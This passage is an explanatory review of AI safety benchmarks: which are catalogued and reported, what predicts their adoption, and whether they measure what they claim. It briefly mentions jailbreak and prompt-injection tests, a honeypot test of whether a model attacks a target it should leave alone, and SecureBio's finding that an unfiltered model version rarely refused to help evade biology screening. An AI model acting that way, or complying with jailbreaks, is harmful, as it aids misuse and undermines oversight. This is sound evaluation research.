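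Solanke's catalogue puts only seven of its 195 benchmarks in a "Popular" tier. This is weak evidence that reuse and citations are concentrated in a few benchmarks, because the tiers mix popularity with complexity. Solanke grades the other benchmarks by complexity (68 "High", 94 "Medium" and 26 "Low"), but labels a benchmark "Popular", whatever its complexity, if it is already a community standard or has many citations. The label therefore partly restates the citation counts and can't independently confirm them. Solanke also classes 137 of the benchmarks' GitHub repositories as stale, but the paper gives no cut-off for "stale". An old list of questions may need no updates, whereas scoring code can stop working when other software changes.

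Two papers from spring 2026 still cite or use safety benchmarks released between 2020 and 2024. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* lists RealToxicityPrompts, BBQ, TruthfulQA, AdvBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench as popular, and the study of safety-critical parameters tests models on AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak.

### One name, several measurements

A shared name can hide differences in what researchers measure. Solanke gives several examples of benchmarks that use the same term for different scores:

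| Term | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| Safety score | Keeping forbidden information secret; giving advice that is safe for a particular student; a weighted measure of medical safety |
| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests, where a high score is good; refusing harmless ones, where a high score is bad |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks that work; the number of different strategies that work; a grade for how severe the results are |

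The first of these safety scores comes from the NESSiE benchmark. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so NESSiE also reports how often a model both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information. Solanke's examples show that such mismatches exist, but Solanke does not count how many of the 195 benchmarks they affect.

A single dataset can produce several scores. *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026), a paper on steering models' behaviour, reports four for TruthfulQA. Two compare a model's written answer with reference answers. The other two, MC1 and MC2, use the probabilities the model assigns to a list of options. If the model gives 40% to the one true answer and 35% and 25% to two false ones, MC1 gives full marks because the true answer has the highest probability, while MC2 gives 0.40, the total probability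 of true answers.

The same paper uses only the BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer, so it leaves out questions like the one about Maria and John at the gym.

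## Which safety benchmarks do developers report when they release a model?

Developers report few public safety benchmarks when they release a model, and different developers mostly report different ones. Much of the safety evidence in release documents comes from private tests, which outsiders can't repeat. In 2025, model announcements dealt almost entirely with abilities such as mathematics and coding, and developers usually put safety results in longer documents such as system cards.

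### Twenty-nine releases in 2024

After cataloguing the open safety datasets, Röttger and colleagues checked which ones developers used. They took the top 50 entries on 25 July 2024 from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. These entries came from 29 model releases, all by companies. They then looked for numerical safety results in each release's technical report, blog post or model card.

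Sixteen releases had at least one such result. Thirteen had results on open datasets and 11 had results on data that the developer kept private, so eight must have had both:

| Data behind the safety results | Releases |
|---|---|
| Open datasets only | 5 |
| Open datasets and private data | 8 |
| Private data only | 3 |
| No safety results | 13 |

The developers of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3 used only private data. The 13 releases without safety results included GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list. OpenAI's blog post about it described safety measures but gave no figures.

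Only 14 open safety datasets appeared in the 29 releases, and six of them appeared once. TruthfulQA appeared most often, in eight releases, followed by BBQ in six. AnthropicRedTeam, a record of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, appeared in three releases, as did ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, two tests of toxic text.

Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of ability, so its lead among reported safety benchmarks overstates their interest in safety. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting results. Its example for the open model OLMo 2 also treats TruthfulQA as a test of ability, listing it under "Knowledge" and giving Tülu 3 Safety as the only safety result.

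Buyers and researchers could rarely compare two models on safety because the releases had so few tests in common. Eight of the 29 releases reported TruthfulQA, so readers could use it to compare at most 28 of the 406 possible pairs of releases, or about 7%. For BBQ, the figure was 15 pairs, or just under 4%.

The five most popular datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although most of the catalogue was newer. Röttger and colleagues see this as a problem for ecological validity. RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen both require a model to continue a piece of text, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

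### Announcements in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. It covers press releases and company blogs but excludes model cards, where developers usually put their safety results. It therefore describes how developers advertise their models and can't show which safety tests they ran or published elsewhere.

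The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

Some developers release far more models than others, so a simple count would favour their preferred tests. Baack and colleagues instead ranked benchmarks by a geometric mean:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A benchmark that one developer mentions in 16 releases scores √(1 × 16) = 4. One that four developers mention in a single release each scores √(4 × 4), which is also 4. By this measure, the fifteen most popular benchmarks were:

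| Main subject | Benchmarks, with overall rank |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 (1), AIME 2024 (5), MATH (11), HMMT 2025 (15) |
| Knowledge and reasoning | GPQA Diamond (2), MMLU-Pro (4), MMMU (6), Humanity's Last Exam (9), MMLU (10), MMMLU (11) |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (3), SWE-bench Verified (7), Aider Polyglot (13) |
| Factual accuracy | SimpleQA (8) |
| Following instructions | IF-Eval (13) |

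None of the fifteen is a safety benchmark, although GPQA came out of safety research. Baack and colleagues write that none of the 231 addresses bias, harm or safety. For example, they found no tests of how models portray race and gender, or of whether models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Their claim is slightly too strong, because their own classification includes two benchmarks on health questions, a category they define as covering both accuracy and safety.

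Capability scores were also hard to compare, though less so than the safety scores of 2024. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements. Two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time (0.468 × 0.468), compared with 7% for TruthfulQA in the earlier review. The two studies cover different years and kinds of document, so the comparison is rough.

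Industry's share of benchmark authorship appears to be rising. Across all the benchmarks in the announcements, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Industry's share was higher still, at 64.5%, for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used.

These figures may exaggerate the trend, because Baack and colleagues compared new and old benchmarks within one year's announcements. A company can use its own new test immediately, while developers may take time to adopt one from a university. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they reported for their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. If developers came to prefer industry's tests for safety as well, the many datasets from universities and non-profit organisations would be at a disadvantage.

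Developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or tool use, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases.

### How GPQA became a headline score

GPQA's purpose changed more completely. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 to support research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. According to Baack and colleagues, Rein's team expected that AI systems able to advance human knowledge would produce answers that even specialists would struggle to check.

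An experiment on this problem needs questions whose answers the researchers know, so that they can tell whether the supervision worked. The supervisor must be unable to look the answers up, or there would be no gap in knowledge to study. GPQA's questions therefore cover science that experts know but non-experts can't easily find online. In one possible experiment, a non-expert questions a model about its answer and then decides whether to accept it. The researchers measure how often the non-expert decides correctly and compare different methods of supervision.

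Developers can also use questions like these as a hard exam by leaving out the supervisor, giving the questions directly to a model and publishing the percentage it gets right. By 2025, GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, was the most popular benchmark among Western developers and the eighth most popular among Chinese ones. Baack and colleagues class it as a test of general knowledge, although 47% of its questions are about chemistry, 43% about physics and 10% about biology.

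Baack and colleagues argue that a high GPQA score implies that a model has outgrown human oversight, which suits a developer that wants its product to seem superhuman. The score shows that the model can answer difficult science questions, but only an experiment with supervisors could show whether a supervisor with a good method could catch its mistakes.

Developers have also presented results from ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, both as an achievement and as a reason for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench alongside 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes ExploitBench, but treats skill at attacking software as a possible danger.

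### Public safety benchmarks from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

For public safety benchmarks, Desai and colleagues provide better evidence than the study of announcements. They checked which of their 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, appeared in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Developer | Release | Benchmarks from the set of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | BBQ, MMLU |
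| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | MMLU |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | BBQ, MMLU |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BBQ, MMLU |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | MMLU |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MMLU |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | WMDP, a sycophancy test |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 Beta | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | MMLU |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | None |

"None" here means none of the 56 benchmarks, so a developer may have reported other safety tests. Some version of MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, appeared in eight of the 11 releases. The only other benchmarks to appear were BBQ, WMDP (a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons) and the sycophancy test, so at least 36 of the 39 safety benchmarks did not appear.

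TruthfulQA, the most reported safety dataset in 2024, was among the missing benchmarks. So were HarmBench and XSTest, which researchers often use and evaluation suites often include. A benchmark's popularity in research papers is therefore a poor guide to whether these companies report it.

BBQ appeared in three of the 11 releases. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. The public evidence about bias in GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 therefore depended on a test whose accuracy score may largely reflect reasoning.

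### System cards in autumn 2026

Recent system cards cover many more dangers than release documents did in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, health advice, deception, and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning before its assessment of the most dangerous capabilities begins on page 71.

The table gives examples of the tests in four cards, two from September and two from November. The examples for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the headings of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its card. Many of the others come from headings or summaries, which leave out tests that appear only in the body of a card, so the table does not list every test.

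| Kind of test | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with their own names | HealthBench, ExploitGym | ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| Tests under general headings | Challenging prompts, jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception about coding work | Harmlessness, malicious influence campaigns, prompt injection |
| Tests by outside organisations | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio | METR |

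(A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules. Apollo Research and METR are organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.)

A benchmark named in a system card may not be independent of the developer. OpenAI, for example, created HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. The same name can also refer to different measurements. Solving the hacking tasks in ExploitGym shows hacking skill, but OpenAI uses difficult ones as the setting for a test of obedience. It plants a honeypot, a tempting target that the model should leave alone, and checks whether the model declines to attack it.

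Many of the other tests use private material. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Requests from real use may give such a test better ecological validity than the invented questions in many public benchmarks. Keeping the requests private also makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. But outside researchers can't inspect the requests, check the scoring or give the same test to Claude.

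Outside testers can reduce this problem without making the questions public. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October, 22 days before the public release, and tested several versions, including one without the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. An early version without the filters rarely refused to help evade screening, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused.

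After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. The versions with all the safeguards switched on had refused throughout, so the weak layer of protection would not have shown up in the finished product's score. SecureBio could also compare the result with those of earlier OpenAI models. Its findings are more informative than a public benchmark score, but they depend on OpenAI's willingness to give a tester access to unfinished versions.

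Announcements have also begun to discuss safety more openly than Baack and colleagues found in 2025. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on safety and alignment. Neither example shows that the companies have returned to reporting public safety benchmarks.

### Habit, comparison or flattering results?

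Developers might report a test because they reported it last time, because it allows comparison with rivals, or because the result makes their model look good. The evidence for habit is strongest within a single company. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card in September, then *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in October. All three have headings for challenging prompts, users under 18, jailbreaks, prompt injection, HealthBench, simulated conversations about mental health, and errors that users had flagged. The October documents also added a new test, MentalHealthBench.

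Repeating tests lets OpenAI see whether a new model is safer than the last one, but the repetition could also come from a shared template. Three documents from an eight-week period show little about long-term habits.

Developers do change which safety benchmarks they report over longer periods. OpenAI reported BBQ for GPT-5 but, according to Desai and colleagues, not for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Developers also replace capability tests quickly, and 59.7% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements had come out in 2024 or 2025. The popular safety datasets in the 2024 review were older, which may mean developers felt less pressure to update them.

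Developers' desire to compare their models with rivals' explains much less of their choice of benchmarks. If comparison mattered greatly to them, they would settle on a few shared safety tests, as they partly have with AIME and GPQA for capabilities. At least two companies report each of BBQ and ExploitGym, but there is little sign of a common set.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, show that readers can rarely check a developer's score against another source. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

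Missing details make such differences in scores hard to explain. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the limit on answer length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and metric. In cases where both developers and outsiders had reported, developers had filled in 0.0% of the required fields and outsiders 16.6%. The differences in scores could come from honest variations in method, and the figures don't show that developers' scores were usually higher.

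The evidence that developers choose benchmarks that flatter their models comes mostly from capability tests. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress, citing the changing labels, the lack of overlap and the growing number of tests that companies made themselves. Choosing flattering benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would building different products that need different tests. The study also does not show that developers hide bad safety results, because it did not cover the documents where those results would appear.

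Researchers could test whether developers report safety benchmarks selectively by finding public ones that a developer reported for one model and dropped for the next. They would run the dropped and retained benchmarks on the newer model, using the developer's original settings where possible. If the newer model did worse than its predecessor mainly on the dropped benchmarks, selective reporting would be the more likely explanation. If both models had near-perfect scores on the dropped benchmarks, the developer may have dropped them because they no longer distinguished between its models. Researchers could start with BBQ, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.2.

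## Do famous authors, institutions or working code bring a benchmark into use?

Safety benchmarks with a prominent author tend to get more citations than others, and benchmarks with working code get more than those with no accessible code. Both findings come from Chu and colleagues, who did the first systematic study of what correlates with the adoption of safety benchmarks. These correlations don't show that fame or working code leads people to use a benchmark. Software packages, prizes and standards bodies may also help a benchmark spread, but there is little evidence of how much.

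### Thirty-one benchmarks and 382 other papers

The team searched two indexes of academic papers for benchmarks on three problems: jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model presenting something false as fact). The benchmarks had to be dated between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 1 November 2024. The team kept 31 of 39 candidates: 13 on hallucination, 12 on jailbreaks and six on prompt injection. The study therefore leaves out older tests such as BBQ and TruthfulQA, and whole subjects such as social bias.

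The team compared the 31 benchmarks with 382 papers that addressed the same problems but did not introduce a benchmark. These papers came from four reading lists on GitHub, which also included all the benchmarks. Every paper in the study had already attracted some attention, so the results may not apply to more obscure work.

Chu and colleagues used five signs of adoption: citations, citations per day, GitHub stars, stars per day, and the number of scientific fields that the citing papers came from. They then looked for links with the quality of the code and with 11 outside factors:

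| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Authors | Number of authors; highest citation count of any author; highest h-index of any author |
| Institutions | Number of institutions; whether any is a company; best place in each of two university rankings |
| Location | Region; number of regions |
| Publication | Leading conference, other conference, or unpublished |
| Visibility | How often the paper appears in web searches on its topic |

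Benchmark papers were not cited more than the other papers, averaging 30.6 citations against 47.8. A few famous papers can pull up an average, so the team also used a test based on ranks, which showed no significant difference in citations per day (p = 0.309). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Benchmark papers tended to have more GitHub stars than the other papers (p = 0.004).

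### The most prominent author

A researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. Chu and colleagues scored each benchmark by the highest h-index among its authors, so one eminent co-author is enough for a high score, however little that person contributed.

This score had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with citations per day, 0.73 with total citations and 0.68 with the number of fields. GitHub stars correlated more strongly with the highest citation count of any author, at 0.58 for total stars and 0.55 for stars per day.

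The correlation of 0.71 is unlikely to be due to chance. The team shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often a correlation this strong would appear by accident, and set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of correlations they had tested. The strength of the link is less certain because the sample has only 31 benchmarks. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85.

Three other factors showed no significant link with citations per day:

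| Factor | p-value |
|---|---|
| A company's involvement | 0.834 |
| Region | 0.152 |
| Publication status | 0.072 |

The p-value for publication status is close enough to 0.05 that a larger study might find a link. The team also surveyed 42 safety researchers, of whom 17 thought that where a paper is published affects its influence and 21 thought that it doesn't. Most respondents believed that the authors' prominence and institution both matter. The correlations support this view for prominence, but Chu and colleagues don't report a significant link between adoption and a university's ranking.

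### Running the code

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run every benchmark on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They followed each benchmark's instructions and gave up if its example still did not work after four hours of setup and debugging. The work took them over 220 hours. When their results differed, the team used the better one.

The percentages that Chu and colleagues report correspond to these numbers:

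| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after changes | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| Had no code to run | 7 |

Of the 24 benchmarks that had code, half ran without modification. The paper's headline figure is that only 39% of benchmark repositories did, but this is 12 out of all 31 benchmarks, including the seven with no code to run. The paper's figure of 61% for repositories that need modifications is too high for the same reason.

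The most common faults were wrong versions of software libraries and file paths that did not exist on the tester's machine. A benchmark can also stop working even if nobody has changed its code. For example, 21 of the 27 public repositories use OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. Four of the 21 used the old commands without specifying the version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work.

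Getting a runnable benchmark to finish its example took about two hours on average. In the survey, 32 of the 42 researchers said they typically spend less than two hours checking whether a repository is usable. Many potential users might therefore give up on a benchmark that would eventually have worked.

### Working code compared with no code

Chu and colleagues divided the benchmarks according to how well their code ran and compared citations per day:

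| Comparison | Difference in citations per day |
|---|---|
| Runnable code and no accessible code | Higher with runnable code (p = 0.004) |
| Code that ran without changes and no accessible code | Higher with code that ran (p = 0.005) |
| Code that needed changes and no accessible code | Not significant |
| Runnable code and code that failed | Not significant |
| Code that ran without changes and code that needed them | Not significant |

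The study does not show that working code attracts more citations than broken code. Only three benchmarks had code that failed, too few for a useful comparison. The significant results all involve benchmarks without accessible code, and those may differ in other ways. A team that publishes no code may also do less to promote its benchmark or answer users' questions.

None of the eight measures of code quality correlated significantly with any of the five signs of adoption. The measures included the Pylint score for errors and style, the number of possible paths through the program, and how quickly the authors replied to reported problems.

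This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study could easily have missed a moderate link. It compared eight measures with five signs, which makes 40 correlations. If the team's correction for repeated testing covered all 40, a correlation among 27 repositories would need to be about 0.6 to pass the strictest step. The survey answers are consistent with a link, since 20 of the 42 researchers said that better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, while 14 said that it makes no difference.

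A benchmark can become popular without careful documentation. JailbreakBench is widely cited. Its public files include 940 answers in which a model gave harmful material, such as instructions for phishing, but contain no warning about responsible use. Only two of the 31 benchmarks had appropriate ethical guidance alongside their code.

### Reputation or better work?

Chu and colleagues suggest that the link between prominent authors and citations could come from the Matthew effect or from better work. Both could be true, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

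The prominent authors' code was not significantly better, which is some evidence against the idea that they are just more careful. But well-written code doesn't make a benchmark valid, and the team did not measure validity, so they would have found the same correlation whether the famous authors' benchmarks were the best or only the best known.

Fame and working code could also go together, since a large research group may have both an eminent professor and an engineer who maintains the software. Some of the apparent effect of one factor could then be due to the other. Statisticians usually put both factors into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten cases per factor, so 31 benchmarks are enough for about three factors.

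Chu and colleagues ran two regressions with eight factors each, but they put the authors and institutions in one and the code measures in the other, so neither can show whether fame still matters among benchmarks with equally good code. In the regression on authors, a higher h-index went with more citations, while a higher citation count for the top author went with fewer. Two measures of fame are unlikely to have opposite effects. It is more likely that they overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects. The team reports these results only for completeness and bases no conclusions on them.

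Fame may also increase a benchmark's citations more than its use, if researchers cite a famous group's benchmark because reviewers expect to see it but then test their model on something else.

An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would choose a benchmark from a set of descriptions, and only half of the researchers would see the real authors' names. If both halves chose the famous groups' benchmarks equally often, the names would not be what attracts people.

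### Companies and elite institutions

Koch and colleagues found that twelve institutions made the datasets behind more than half of all use. This is compatible with the lack of a link between company involvement and adoption. The twelve included universities as well as companies, and a few institutions can dominate even if companies do no better than universities in general.

Suppose five companies and five universities each publish a benchmark. In each group, one benchmark gets 1,000 citations and the other four get ten each. One company and one university then have 96% of the citations between them, but companies and universities have equal totals.

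The factor that Chu and colleagues used is also very broad. It puts a small start-up in the same category as Google, and it counts a benchmark as industrial even if only one of its authors works for a company. In the census by Röttger and colleagues, 75 of the 144 safety datasets had at least one author from industry. The two rankings of institutions cover only universities, so they can't measure the standing of Anthropic or Microsoft.

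Koch and colleagues counted uses of datasets across machine learning up to June 2021, while Chu and colleagues counted citations of recent benchmarks on three safety problems. Chu and colleagues' result suggests that a company's name alone does not bring citations in AI safety, but it does not show that all institutions have an equal chance of being cited.

### Ready-made packages

Before a benchmark can spread, people outside the original team have to make it work with their own models and software. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the "reimplementation step" in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They cite a report by Ganguli and colleagues that setting up BBQ properly took many hours and many difficult decisions, even though it is a multiple-choice test.

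Biderman and colleagues maintain the Evaluation Harness, a free package from the research group EleutherAI that spares most users this work. Once someone has added a benchmark with a default set-up, others can run it on their own models. Röttger and colleagues recommend adapting such a package for safety tests, so that developers can run the same tests in the same way.

Packages have a documented effect on how people run a benchmark. Many users keep the default settings, which can change scores a great deal. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two formats. In the first, the software compares how likely the model finds the text of each answer. In the second, the model sees lettered options and picks a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first format and 72.4% in the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%.

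The Harness's default procedures are mainly those used by the companies and research groups that train models. If these model trainers agree on a procedure, it becomes the default, even if the benchmark's authors published a different one. Biderman and colleagues explain that model trainers are hard to influence and have so much power in the field that many users will copy them anyway. The reputation of model trainers can therefore affect how people use a benchmark as well as which one they choose.

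Public leaderboards can have an even stronger effect. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their scores on a fixed set of tests in the Harness. Some developers responded by training their models to suit the leaderboard's format, down to the characters that separated the parts of a question.

It is less clear how many new users a benchmark gains from joining a package. The run counts in *Every Eval Ever* suggest that people run whole sets of benchmarks together, but packages tend to include benchmarks that are already popular. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how this selection works at Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 70 tests that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create.

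The maintainers of Inspect Evals favour tests that have research citations and come from major laboratories or academic groups. They also look for tests that are hard enough to separate the leading models, have results to compare with, and fill gaps in the collection. Benchmarks in Inspect Evals would therefore probably have more citations than others even if being added had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to track each benchmark's use before and after it was added, and compare it with the use of similar benchmarks that were not added.

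Volunteers for Inspect Evals also repair some of the faults that Chu and colleagues found. Teams of five to ten spend five weeks rewriting benchmarks for the collection and checking one another's work. They run leading models on part of each test and investigate any score that differs from the original by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because authors often leave out details of their settings. The state of the original code matters much less to people who run the repaired version.

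This could weaken the link between code quality and adoption. But Inspect Evals can't explain why Chu and colleagues found no such link, because it only appeared in late 2024, at about the time their data end. Abbas and colleagues also warn that a mistake in Inspect Evals could spread to everyone who relies on it.

Inspect, the software underneath the collection, has gained users of its own. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests, is built on Inspect partly to encourage others to use the software, and it names AstaBench as another project that does. This shows that Inspect is spreading, but not that people are running more of the safety tests in the collection.

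HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University, shows that a package can produce many results without changing what developers report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives its scores for nearly 40 models, based on five benchmarks that include BBQ and HarmBench. The same report checked whether the developers of seven leading models from 2025 had published results on nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. Out of 63 possible results, it found five. (It may have missed some, since Desai and colleagues found a WMDP result for Grok 4.1 and the report shows none.)

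### Automatic scoring

Packages work best with tests that a computer can score. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model can express the same correct answer in many ways, and that the best tools for recognising this are themselves language models. Testers can pay people to read the answers, ask a judge model, or turn the questions into multiple choice. Multiple choice is the most common solution in the research literature. It is cheap and always gives the same answers the same score.

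BBQ and WMDP, the safety benchmarks that developers reported in 2025 and early 2026, fit this pattern because both are multiple-choice tests. But they also differ from their competitors in age, subject and authorship, so their format may not be why developers reported them. Automatic scoring also doesn't guarantee that everyone can run a test. Many standard set-ups need the probability that a model gives to each answer, which many companies don't reveal to outside users. Independent testers then have to use a different method or rely on the developer's own score.

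### Prizes

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, opened SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks, in March 2024, with $250,000 in prizes and support from Schmidt Sciences. It received nearly 100 entries. Judges considered how clearly each one assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be and how easy it was to measure. The Center announced in its spring 2025 newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, that three benchmarks had won $50,000 each and five had won $20,000 each.

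At least two of the top three were already attracting attention before they won, so the prize can't have caused that earlier attention. Cybench tests hacking ability with 40 tasks from professional-level competitions. By the time it won, Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had used it. AgentDojo tests whether AI agents can resist prompt injection. Its co-developer Invariant Labs had presented it at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2024 and had reported a lot of interest from other researchers.

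Cybench also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a prize from other advantages. It won a prize, but it also has well-known supervisors and a place in Inspect Evals, a major package. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, its student authors worked under Stanford professors Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dan Boneh. One of the two Stanford centres behind Cybench also runs HELM.

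Its code was also public. The competition's rules, in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, required entrants to put their code and data on GitHub unless the benchmark dealt with a dangerous ability. This may be the prize's most useful effect, because even entrants who did not win had a reason to publish their code.

Researchers could estimate the effect of winning by comparing the entries that just won with those that just missed. These should be of similar quality, so a large difference in later use would probably come from the prize. But with only eight winners, the study could detect only a very large effect. Researchers had used the award-winning dataset about students only once, so a prize doesn't guarantee use.

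### Standards bodies

MLCommons, an industry association known for its tests of computer speed, launched the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024 with more than 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. AIwire (2024) reports that developers did not see the prompts in advance or have access to the model that judged the answers. Each system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The technical report, *AILuminate*, acknowledges that the judging model's verdicts are sometimes uncertain and that the test does not cover longer conversations.

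Most of the benchmarks in this section spread when researchers download and run them. AILuminate could instead spread because customers, auditors or regulators ask for a grade. Citations and GitHub stars would miss much of this use.

MLCommons is trying to create that demand. It reports that two technical standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. It is also helping to write another standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark. MLCommons thinks that international standards should set broad goals and that benchmarks such as AILuminate should turn them into specific measurements. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme to help organisations check the reliability of AI systems, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

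Support from such large organisations could bring AILuminate into wide use whether or not it is the most valid test. But a standard doesn't require the tests it gives as examples, so being listed leads to adoption only if companies then run the test. MLCommons also has a conflict of interest because it is helping to define a good benchmark while promoting its own, and so do Google and Microsoft because they make models that AILuminate could grade.

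The published grades are of limited use to customers so far. The ones Stanford HAI discusses are for 2024 models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi 4. MLCommons has also tested how well models resist jailbreaks, and nearly all did worse than under normal conditions. But that version of the benchmark is a trial, and the results list the models only by number, so customers can't use them to choose a model.

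## Do the safety benchmarks in use measure what they claim to measure?

Some popular safety benchmarks largely measure something other than their stated subject. TruthfulQA scores and BBQ accuracy correlate with models' general ability, and HarmBench combines several kinds of behaviour in one number. Tests of over-refusal come closer to measuring what they claim to. There is much less evidence about whether safety scores predict how models behave with real users, and the little there is favours other methods.

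### Safety scores that rise with general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a developer could raise its safety scores just by building a more capable model. The title is the paper's term for presenting ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 ability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the test scores on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the capability score, captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with every safety score arranged so that higher meant safer.

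Here is the calculation for three invented models and two ability tests. When there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, the method gives each a weight of about 0.71.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Maths, rescaled | Knowledge, rescaled | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | -1.22 | -1.02 | -1.59 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 0.00 | -0.34 | -0.24 | 70 |
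| C | 80 | 85 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.83 | 65 |

Model A's capability score is 0.71 × (-1.22 - 1.02), or -1.59. The models rank C, B, A by capability and B, C, A by safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 - 12/24, or 0.5.

The real results varied widely:

| Benchmark | Stated subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
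| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Questions for research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| BBQ, questions that contain the answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks | -0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | -0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | -0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's views | -0.67 |
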